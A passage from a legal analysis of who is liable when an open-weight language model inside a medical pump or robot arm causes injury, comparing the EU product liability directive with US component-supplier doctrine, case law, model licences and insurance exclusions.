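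An authorised representative might be a more useful defendant. The directive includes anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. The AI Act requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative unless they qualify for its open-source exemption. If weights are a product and the directive's own exemption doesn't apply, the directive's wording seems to make this representative liable for a defective model. That would be a large risk for a firm hired to keep documents and correspond with the authorities.

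The patient can also sue the foreign developer directly, since the directive doesn't exclude manufacturers outside the EU, but a court in the United States or China might not enforce a European judgment. Collecting money would be much easier if the developer had property or bank accounts in the EU.

### Joint liability and recourse

If the pump maker and the developer are both liable for the same harm, the patient can demand the full amount from either (joint and several liability). The patient can't collect twice, but doesn't have to work out how much each company contributed to the harm. A nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what either company owes the patient, although the patient's own mistake can. No contract or licence can limit the patient's rights under the directive.

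A company that has paid the patient can seek recourse from other companies that are liable under Article 8. National law decides how they share the cost. An exempt developer is not liable under Article 8, so the pump maker can't use this right against it and would need another basis in national law.

The directive also protects a small software developer from recourse claims by the pump maker, but only if the pump maker has agreed by contract to waive them. The developer must have been a small enterprise when it put the software on the market, with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These limits cover the developer together with any partner and linked companies, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology group would not qualify. The patient can still sue the developer even if the pump maker has signed a waiver.

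Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this waiver out. The German government considered a special rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements.

### Case A with a claim for €1 million

Suppose the patient's losses come to €1 million. The pump and the model both went on the market in 2027, and the hospital did nothing wrong. The model had learned a wrong morphine conversion, and the pump had no dose ceiling.

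**The developer is exempt.** A university group published the model under Apache 2.0 and earns nothing from it. An error that began in the model injures the patient, who sues the pump maker and receives €1 million. The pump maker cannot recover any of that from the university under the directive, so it bears the whole cost.

**The developer is commercial.** A company published the weights to attract customers to its paid service, and a court finds that the exemption doesn't apply. The patient can collect €1 million from either company and chooses the pump maker. If a national court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the pump maker and 30% to the developer, the pump maker can recover €300,000 from the developer. The pump maker recovers nothing if the developer proves that the pump's design was to blame, or if the developer is a small enterprise with a valid waiver.

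Suppose the pump maker is insolvent, has no insurance and can pay its creditors only 5% of what it owes. If the developer is exempt, the patient gets €50,000 of the €1 million owed. If the developer is liable, the patient can collect the full €1 million from it, even though its share of the responsibility is only 30%. The developer can then claim €700,000 from the pump maker but receives €35,000.

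| | Patient receives | Pump maker pays in the end | Developer pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt developer | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Commercial developer | €1,000,000 | €700,000 | €300,000 |
| Insolvent pump maker, exempt developer | €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| Insolvent pump maker, commercial developer | €1,000,000 | €35,000 | €965,000 |

The exemption therefore matters most to the patient when the pump maker can't pay. The Medical Device Regulation makes this less likely by requiring manufacturers to have sufficient financial coverage for product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. That coverage may not be enough if one faulty model injures many patients. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover their losses, but doesn't require them to.

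### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws. France and six others had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

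Germany's parliament passed its new product liability act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's blog. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Other countries may also have adopted their laws since August, but several were very unlikely to meet the deadline. Long delays have happened before, as when France implemented the 1985 directive almost ten years late.

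If a country is late in transposing the directive, its existing product liability law continues to apply. A patient can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite national law. The Court of Justice mentioned this duty of interpretation in *Veedfald*. A patient may be able to rely on the directive directly against a public hospital that built its own pump, because the hospital is part of the state. The patient might also be able to claim damages from the government for its delay, but the conditions are strict.

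An Austrian patient injured by a pump sold in mid-December 2026 could still sue the pump maker under the old law, because a pump is a product whatever software it runs. The patient would have more trouble getting the maker's records than under the new law, and more trouble proving the defect without the new presumptions. Suing the model developer would be harder still, since the old law doesn't clearly treat software as a product.

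## Can the model developer be sued in the United States as a component supplier?

An injured patient in the United States can sue the model developer, but to win, the patient will usually have to prove that the model itself was defective or that the developer helped design it into the device. This makes US law more favorable to component suppliers than EU law. US law can also be more favorable to the pump maker in case A, because FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most injury claims against a manufacturer.

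US product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so the rules vary by state. Many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of the case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute is now also working on AI liability.

### The component parts doctrine

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* applies to anyone in the business of supplying components. The supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of these situations:

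- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The facts of the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) resemble case B. Davis worked on a press line in a Sharp factory that made microwave ovens. Orii drew up the line's layout to Sharp's specifications, and Komatsu supplied the presses. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when interrupted. But the layout put a robot unloader in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

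Orii settled. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law limited component makers' liability. The Tennessee court adopted section 5 and found that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine. Davis's expert had criticised the line, not the press as a separate product.

Courts reason that without the rule, a supplier would have to hire experts in every customer's business to check designs it had no part in, even though the company assembling the product already has that job. In an earlier Tennessee case, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace maker was not liable, because the furnace heated and stored metal properly and the worker's employer had created the pit.

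This reasoning applies even more strongly to an open-model developer than to Komatsu, because Komatsu knew its customer and sent a technician to install the presses. But it depends on the assembler being able to judge the part it buys, and a pump maker can do that only partly without the training data.

Related rules protect suppliers of raw materials, bulk suppliers and suppliers that sell to expert buyers. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes, California courts consider whether the material is inherently dangerous, whether the buyer significantly alters it, whether the supplier helped design the end product, and whether the buyer could discover and disclose the hazards. The pump maker's fine-tuning and its duty to analyse hazards favour the developer.

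The expert-buyer rule is less helpful to the developer. Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a supplier in California can leave it to the buyer to warn end users if it reasonably relies on the buyer to do so. The supplier must also have warned the buyer, or know that the buyer is or should be aware of the specific danger. The pump maker knows that language models make mistakes, but not that this one multiplies certain morphine doses by ten. The developer had never heard of the pump maker, so it can hardly claim to have relied on it to warn anyone.

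The California Supreme Court limited the component parts doctrine in *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016), where a foundry worker alleged that fumes and dust from metals and moulding materials had made him ill while he was using them as their suppliers intended. The court held that the doctrine did not protect the suppliers, because the materials had allegedly hurt him directly and not as part of a finished product. By the same reasoning, a developer probably couldn't use the doctrine if a hospital ran the unmodified model and a doctor relied on its answer.

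### When is a general model defective in itself?

US product liability law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a thousand. Every copy of a weights file is identical, so this category rarely applies, except when the file was corrupted before the developer posted it.

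Data poisoning is a harder case. The California instruction quotes the Restatement's rule that a seller of contaminated raw material is liable for the harm the contamination causes. A patient could argue that false medical articles in the training data contaminated the model in the same way. The developer would answer that the model is exactly what its training process was bound to produce, so any fault lies in the design. The patient's argument would be stronger if the developer had said its medical data was screened.

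To prove a design defect, the patient in many states has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a model, that might mean cleaner data, extra training on drug calculations, or training to refuse requests for doses. Open weights help the patient because an expert can retrain a copy to correct the morphine error and check that the model still does everything else as well as before. This would show that a correction was possible, but not that the developer should have known which of the model's many errors to correct. Evidence that similar models released around the same time got the conversion right would be more persuasive.

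The developer would rely on the furnace case and argue that its model writes and codes as promised. That argument is weaker if the developer has promoted the model's scores on medical exams.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that asking whether a design is defective often suits AI models poorly. Because developers don't choose a model's weights directly, asking a jury about alternative designs is a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. In California, once the patient shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer should win easily if the jury counts the benefits of everything people do with a popular general model, but it would have almost no benefit to show if the jury counts only the benefit of leaving the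 morphine error uncorrected.

An inadequate warning is probably the easiest defect to prove. Suppose the developer's own tests showed that the model often failed at drug arithmetic, and the model card didn't mention it. The patient could argue that the pump maker would have chosen another model or fitted a dose ceiling if it had known. According to Ramakrishnan, many courts make this argument easier by assuming that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption").

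The patient has to prove whichever defect they allege. Lawyers call the component parts rule a defence, but under the California instruction the injured person must establish one of the exceptions. In the EU, the developer of a defective model has to prove that the pump's design was to blame.

### Would documentation, support or a joint project count as taking part?

The Restatement's commentary gives examples of substantial participation. A supplier participates substantially if the manufacturer invites it to design a component specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. It also does so if it plays a substantial role in deciding which component best serves the product. Neither building a component to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice about it is enough by itself.

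Publishing a model card or fine-tuning guide, or answering questions on a public forum, shouldn't make a developer liable for a badly designed pump. Even a paid support contract may not create liability if the developer's staff only explain how to run the model. The developer could be liable if its staff recommend a particular version for morphine dosing, or work out with the pump maker's engineers how the model's answer should control the motor.

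Collaborating with the manufacturer on the component alone may still not count as substantial participation in integrating it into the product. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida found that designing seats with Saturn was not enough to show that a company had substantially participated in integrating them into Saturn's cars. The court noted that most components are meant to work inside a finished product.

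The rule gives a cautious developer a reason to avoid working with device makers, even though its help could make their devices safer. But participation creates liability only if the integration makes the product defective, which limits the risk. A developer that helped design a pump, for example, would be in a better position if it had insisted on a dose ceiling.

### What happened in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

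The best-known US ruling on an AI component supplier came in a lawsuit over a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after talking for months with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

According to her complaint, the founders developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety policies. They started work on their own company before leaving Google in 2021. In 2023 Google provided the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The next year Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

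In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the component claim against Google to continue. The court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage. It held that Google had not supplied a component if the app merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. On the question of Google's participation, the court relied on the cloud partnership, because Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power.

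The participation ruling is generous to Garcia, because providing computing power looks a lot like a technical service, which is not enough by itself to establish participation under the Restatement's commentary. Google told reporters that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

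No jury or appeals court tested the theory. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The two companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

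An open-model developer would cite the passage about public technology, which helps its case, but its position differs from Google's. The court compared Google with brand-name drug companies whose label a generic manufacturer had copied. The pump in case A contains the developer's own file, altered by fine-tuning, and a court could easily decide that someone who posts a file for others to build with has supplied it.

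The developer's better argument is that it was not involved in making the pump. It had no contract with the pump maker, provided no chips and shared no staff. The *Garcia* court also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing, partly because Google tailored its services to that company. A developer that offers everyone the same download does no such tailoring. The patient in case A would therefore have to prove that the model itself was defective.

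### Is a downloaded model a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, which the Restatement defines as tangible items and other items whose distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible ones. The pump is plainly a product, but the developer distributed only a file, so a strict liability claim against the developer depends on whether that file is also a product.

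Courts have traditionally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A model that directly controls the dose a pump delivers seems closer to the chart than to the book, because no one reviews the model's output before the pump acts on it.

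Recent rulings increasingly treat software as a product, though not consistently. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal court in California allowed product claims over certain features of social media platforms. Also in 2023, a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. The *Garcia* court treated Character.AI as a product only for claims that arose from the app's design, not from the ideas its characters expressed.

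A Lawfare article argues that courts should allow product claims whenever a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which AI can do because of its scale. That test would easily cover a model with millions of downloads, but a patient's ability to sue over one pump would then depend on how many other people use the model. Whether AI models count as products is still disputed. In October 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Bills pending in Congress could settle the question.

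Even if weights are a product, strict liability applies only to commercial sellers and distributors. Under the Restatement, these include companies that give products away to promote another commercial activity. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable that a company releasing weights for commercial advantage is a distributor, and almost certain that a developer without such a motive is not. The EU's open-source exemption makes a similar distinction, but the Restatement's wording on promotional giveaways makes it easier to treat a company that publishes models to sell chips or cloud services as a distributor.

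### Negligence, even for a free model

A developer that escapes strict liability can still face a negligence claim, since people generally owe reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI rests on a discredited theory that charities should not pay for the harm they do. Lawsuits over open-source software have nevertheless been rare. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes this partly to licence terms and a tradition of not suing, and partly to contributors who are unpaid, scattered and often anonymous. The difficulty of suing such contributors hardly applies to a large AI company.

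Choi is right that giving a model away is a poor reason for immunity. But the component parts doctrine often restricts negligence claims too, because courts use it to decide what a supplier should have to anticipate. The doctrine therefore protects the developer better than the open licence does.

The patient must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the overdose. This means showing that the skipped tests of drug arithmetic would probably have revealed the error, and that the developer would then have corrected it or warned people. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused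 it.

Tort law also gives developers a reason to avoid testing. A developer that tests for dosing errors can cite its diligence, but it also creates records that a patient's lawyer can use, and evidence that it knowingly ignored a danger may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan adds that open release can make it harder to prove which model caused a harm, because the developer keeps no record of how the model is used. That problem is smaller for a pump, whose maker should know which model file it installed.

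*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on component law to propose dividing responsibility according to factors such as each party's expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use, and the stage at which precautions are most efficient. These factors would not always favour the same company, since the pump maker is better placed to add a dose ceiling, while the developer is better placed to screen the training data.

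### Could the law that protects suppliers of implant materials cover software?

Congress has protected medical component suppliers before. In the 1980s and 1990s, people injured by jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the manufacturer with Teflon. At least seven of the decisions the Tennessee Supreme Court cited in *Davis* came from lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont usually won, but defending the cases cost far more than it earned from the material, and suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market. Congress found that most devices use materials and parts that were not designed specifically for medical use.

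Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. The Act protects anyone who directly or indirectly supplies a component part or raw material for an implant, and gives suppliers a quick way to have lawsuits dismissed. According to *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc, a supplier can still be liable if it acts as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or if it provides materials that don't meet the contract's requirements.

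The specifications that count under the Act include those a supplier has published, so an accuracy promised in a model card might matter. The bill that the House of Representatives passed stated that its protections "do not protect negligent suppliers". Under the Act, a court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case after a judgment against the manufacturer if the supplier's negligence caused the harm and certain other conditions are met.

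The Act would not help the developer in case A, because a bedside pump is not an implant. An implant generally has to be placed in the body for at least 30 days, or stay in contact with body fluids or internal tissue through a surgical opening for a shorter time. Some drug pumps are implanted under the skin, and a developer whose model ran inside one could try to use the Act.

To be protected by the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, a model developer would have to argue that weights are a "component part", which the Act defines as a manufactured piece of an implant, or a "raw material", which can be a substance or product with a generic use. A general-purpose model has generic uses, and the fear of losing suppliers might apply to AI as it did to Teflon. But Congress wrote the Act for physical materials, and it doesn't mention software. A shortage is also harder to imagine for open models,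 because device makers would keep the copies they already have if a developer stopped publishing.

### When FDA approval protects the pump maker

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing safety requirements for medical devices if those requirements differ from or add to the federal ones. Awarding damages in effect requires a safer device, so the law can also bar, or preempt, injury claims under state law. Whether it does depends largely on how the device reached the market.

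In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The Supreme Court let her claims continue because FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k) review, which had only compared it with older products and had not set specific safety requirements for its design. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took FDA about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices.

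In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The Supreme Court held that premarket approval imposes requirements specific to the device, since the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as FDA approved it. Federal law therefore barred the Riegels' claims for strict liability and negligence. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which allege that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and that state law imposes the same duty.

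If FDA had granted the pump in case A premarket approval without a dose ceiling, that approval would bar the argument that the pump needed one. A parallel claim might succeed if the maker had installed a version of the model other than the one FDA approved.

The patient would then look for someone else to sue, and the developer could become the main defendant other than the hospital. The component parts doctrine still applies, so a badly designed pump is not enough to make the developer liable. The developer can argue that preemption protects it too, because the federal definition of a device includes its components, and a verdict against the weights would mean that a design FDA had approved was defective. The patient would answer that the developer released its model to everyone, long before FDA reviewed any pump, and never had to meet a federal requirement. It is unclear which argument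 would win for an open-weight model.

### Case A under US law

If the FDA cleared the pump through the 510(k) process, the patient has a strong claim against the pump maker. As in the EU, the company that sells the finished product is liable for defective parts inside it. A fixed dose ceiling is a cheap and obvious alternative design, so the patient can probably win without explaining what went wrong in the model's weights.

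The developer is harder to hold liable. If the developer is a noncommercial university group, strict liability almost certainly doesn't apply. A negligence claim would have to overcome the component parts doctrine and, at many public universities, state immunity from lawsuits. If the developer is a company promoting a paid service, the patient must persuade the court that weights are a product, that releasing them was a commercial distribution, and that the morphine error made the model defective in itself.

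A developer abroad might avoid a US court. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a Taiwanese maker of tyre tubes wanted a Japanese valve supplier to share the cost of a motorcycle accident in California. The Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable to make the supplier defend that claim there. An injured Californian would have a better case for jurisdiction than the Taiwanese company had, but publishing model weights that anyone can download is weak evidence that the developer targeted California.

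Compensation can also differ sharply from that in the EU. Many states have limited or abolished joint liability, so each defendant may owe only its own share. As in the EU example, the table assumes losses of 1 million in either currency, with 70% of the responsibility assigned to the pump maker and 30% to the developer. It also assumes a state with no joint liability, where a jury can assign a share of responsibility to a company the patient can't sue.

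| Situation | Patient collects in the EU | Patient collects in that US state |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are liable and can pay | €1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both are liable, but the pump maker is insolvent and pays 5% of what it owes | €1,000,000 | $335,000 |
| Premarket approval bars the claim against the pump maker, and the developer is liable | €1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Premarket approval bars the claim against the pump maker, and the developer is not liable | €1,000,000 | $0 |

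The EU figures in the last two rows assume that the pump maker can pay, because approval by a notified body doesn't protect it from a claim. American juries can award far more than European courts for pain and suffering, so a US patient who wins may receive more than an EU patient would.

In an American lawsuit, lawyers can demand documents from companies that are not defendants, which the EU directive's disclosure rule doesn't allow. A patient who sues only the pump maker could therefore seek the training records and safety tests of a developer based in the US. If those records showed that the developer knew about the morphine error, the patient might be able to add the developer as a defendant, provided the time limit for suing had not run out.

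## Can a licence or contract shift the responsibility?

A licence can change which company ends up paying for an injury, but it can't take away an injured person's right to sue. Most open models come with terms under which the developer promises nothing and the user carries the risk. In case A, these terms bind the pump maker, which accepted them by using the model, but not the patient, who never agreed to them.

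### What the licences contain

Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard open-source licences, let people use a model for any purpose, including in pumps and robot arms. Apache 2.0 covers gpt-oss-120b, and Meta chose it for its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, according to the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (Meta, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT in January 2025.

Meta's older Llama models have their own licence, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), and a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* cover MedGemma and the company's other open medical models.

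All four sets of terms provide the model "as is", with no promise that it works or suits a particular purpose. They differ more on other points, including indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses).

| Terms | Developer's liability to the user | Indemnity from the user | Medical use | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | None, unless the law requires it, as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" | Only if the user offers others its own warranty or support | No restriction | No restriction |
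| MIT | None for "any claim, damages or other liability" | None | No restriction | No restriction |
| Llama 4 | None for lost profits or indirect damages | Covers "any claim by any third party" linked to the user's use of the model | No unlicensed medical practice, but no express ban on medical devices | No operation of "heavy machinery" |
| Google's medical models | None for any damages, direct or indirect, unless the law requires it | Covers injury to "any person" that results from the user's use | Allowed with any necessary approval, but not if a regulator could treat Google as the manufacturer | No specific rule |

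The Llama 4 policy could rule out the pump in case A, even though it doesn't mention medical devices. It forbids activities that risk death or bodily harm, including uses related to "regulated/controlled substances", and morphine is a controlled substance. Meta probably had drug dealing in mind, but the wording is broader than that.

The pump maker has a more basic problem with Llama 4. The policy gives companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, the model card for one of the Llama 4 models, says they are all multimodal. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a US company could build the same pump and sell it in the EU.

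Meta doesn't define "heavy machinery", so it is unclear to the installer in case B whether a factory robot arm counts. The question also affects OpenVLA, a robot model built on Llama 2. Its developers warn that Llama's licence terms therefore apply to it.

Google's terms allow approved medical products, but its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions that affect people's well-being, and gives healthcare as an example. This ban seems to cover a pump that sets doses without a nurse's approval. The pump maker could reply that the ban appears in a list of ways to mislead people, and that its pump does not mislead anyone.

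Google can also end the agreement if it reasonably decides that a regulator may treat Google as a manufacturer because of the pump. The pump maker would then have to delete every copy of the model that it holds or controls, including its fine-tuned versions. After an overdose, those copies would be evidence, and a legal duty to preserve them should override the contract. But the maker might still have to find another model for all its pumps.

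### What the clauses do between the two companies

A disclaimer limits what the pump maker can claim from the developer. In the earlier €1 million example, a pump maker that had paid the patient could recover €300,000 from a commercial developer. If national law lets companies contract out of such claims, a licence like Google's could reduce that amount to zero.

If the patient collected the €1 million from the developer, the developer could use an indemnity like Google's to claim the whole amount from the pump maker, instead of only the pump maker's 70% share. But the developer can recover only what the pump maker is able to pay. If the pump maker is insolvent and pays 5% of its debts, the developer gets €50,000 and bears the other €950,000.

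Meta's indemnity is less certain to cover a claim over an overdose. It refers to any third-party claim, but it comes at the end of a paragraph about intellectual property lawsuits, so the pump maker could argue that it covers only those. It is also missing from the list of sections that survive the end of the agreement, while Google's indemnity is on the equivalent list. California courts are also usually reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

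### Limits on disclaimers

Both Meta and Google choose California law, which voids contract terms that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Courts may be more willing to enforce such a term between two companies.

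A developer that never tested its model on drug arithmetic was probably careless at most. But if a developer's own tests showed tenfold errors in morphine doses and it still recommended the model to pump makers, a court could well find gross negligence.

Apache 2.0 and MIT don't specify which country's law applies, so a German pump maker might be able to rely on German law. There, a company can't use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, or for negligent injury to life, body or health, and courts largely apply these limits between businesses too. However, German lawyers often treat a free licence as a gift, in which case the licensor is generally liable only for intent and gross negligence.

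### Why the patient and the worker are not bound

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. The pump maker can give up its own claims against the developer, but it can't give up the patient's, and the installer can't give up the worker's. EU product liability law is explicit about this. Similarly, under section 18 of the US *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, disclaimers don't bar claims for personal injury from new products.

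A licence can still affect a patient's negligence claim, because it is evidence of who agreed to do what. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a non-AI case about heart-disease prevention software. The licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters.

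A model developer would cite *Sampson*, but it is a closer match for software that advises a doctor than for the pump in case A. The clinic in *Sampson* had a professional who could interpret the scan independently. If the pump acts directly on the model's answer, nobody reviews that answer first unless the maker has designed the pump to require it.

### Does a ban on safety-critical use protect the developer?

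Some developers forbid such uses outright. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Literal Labs, a small AI company, bars customers from using its software, or any model trained with it, in medical devices and industrial control systems. If a pump maker ignored such a ban, the developer could argue that it neither intended nor authorised the use, that it took a sensible precaution, and that the pump maker's decision was the real cause of the overdose.

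If the licence bans use in medical devices, the developer can reasonably argue in a negligence case that the pump maker is responsible, especially if the pump maker read the ban and hid its use of the model. The argument is weaker if the developer could foresee that people would ignore the ban. Product liability law in the EU and in many US states takes account of foreseeable misuse, and a developer that writes a rule about medical devices has obviously thought of them. A bare ban is also a poor warning, because an engineer can't learn from it that the model gets morphine conversions wrong.

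The developer's other publications matter too. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* promotes cervical cancer screening in Zambia, an offline version of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda, and a system that predicts pain spikes in patients with opioid use disorder. Google could hardly claim that it didn't foresee clinical use. But none of these examples involves delivering a drug, so it could still argue that it didn't foresee a pump that sets doses by itself.

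Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what people put into downloaded Llama models or what comes out, which supports a claim that it didn't know Llama was in a particular pump. But it invites some organisations, such as researchers and government agencies, to ask permission for forbidden uses, and considers each request individually. If it approved a request to control a pump or a robot arm, it could no longer argue that the use was unauthorised or that it didn't know about it.

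A developer that bans some uses in its licence can also lose the open-source exemptions in the AI Act and in EU product liability law, which depend partly on users being free to use the model as they wish. Llama 4 has this problem. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't recognise the Llama 4 licence, and Meta calls the Llama licence a "bespoke commercial license". Muse Glimmer's licence has no ban, so Meta can't argue that a pump maker broke one. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK describes the licence as truly open source, though only the weights are public.

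A university group is probably better off keeping the product liability exemption than imposing the ban, because the exemption could prevent a strict liability claim altogether. A large company that makes money from its models may not qualify for the exemption anyway, so it has less to lose from a ban. Either could avoid much of the dilemma by putting the limits in the model card instead of the licence. A statement such as "we have not tested this model for drug dosing, and it makes errors in unit conversion" warns the pump maker without legally restricting anyone's use of the model.

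### Buying a supported version

The pump maker could pay another company for a tested copy of the model. Apache 2.0 expressly allows suppliers to charge for a warranty or indemnity if they act only on their own behalf and protect the original developers from any resulting claims. A supplier that sells its own version would probably lose the EU product liability exemption, which would give the patient another company to sue.

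Customers who pay for access to a model don't automatically get this protection. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* makes customers responsible for following each model's licence. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through a trial service but states that it neither owns nor developed the model. Some suppliers do offer indemnities, but often for a different risk. IBM, for example, indemnifies paying customers of its Granite models against intellectual property claims, which would not cover a claim over an overdose.

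A useful contract would name the exact model file, state its results on drug calculations, and require the supplier to report faults and cover claims for bodily injury up to a realistic amount. The supplier may charge a lot for covering those claims, since it didn't train the model either.

### Do insurers cover AI in devices?

Many ordinary liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an injury it causes because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent AI". The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts forms that most US general liability insurers build on. In July 2025, it published optional standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from their policies, for use from January 2026.

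Form CG 35 08 matters most to the pump maker because it removes product liability cover for bodily injury arising out of generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) quotes a related form's definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning model able to create "content or responses", including text and code. A language model probably meets that definition even if the pump lets it produce only a number. It is less clear whether a robot arm's movements are "responses".

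Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain one. Someone who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

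No leading case has yet shown how courts will interpret these exclusions. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI-related and other allegations. The exclusions could give the pump maker conflicting incentives. To recover money from the developer, it would want to show that the model caused the overdose, but to keep its insurance, it would want to blame a sensor or its own ordinary code.

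Insurers mainly fear that one fault could produce many claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that the clearest new problem is that many policyholders depend on the same foundation model. If ten device makers build on one open model, an insurer that covers all ten could face claims from all of them over a single error. The comparison relies on what insurers state publicly, so it can't show which claims they would pay.

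Some insurers do offer cover for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists three specialist products:

- Munich Re guarantees the performance of AI systems.
- Armilla sells AI cover that requires continuing checks on the model's quality.
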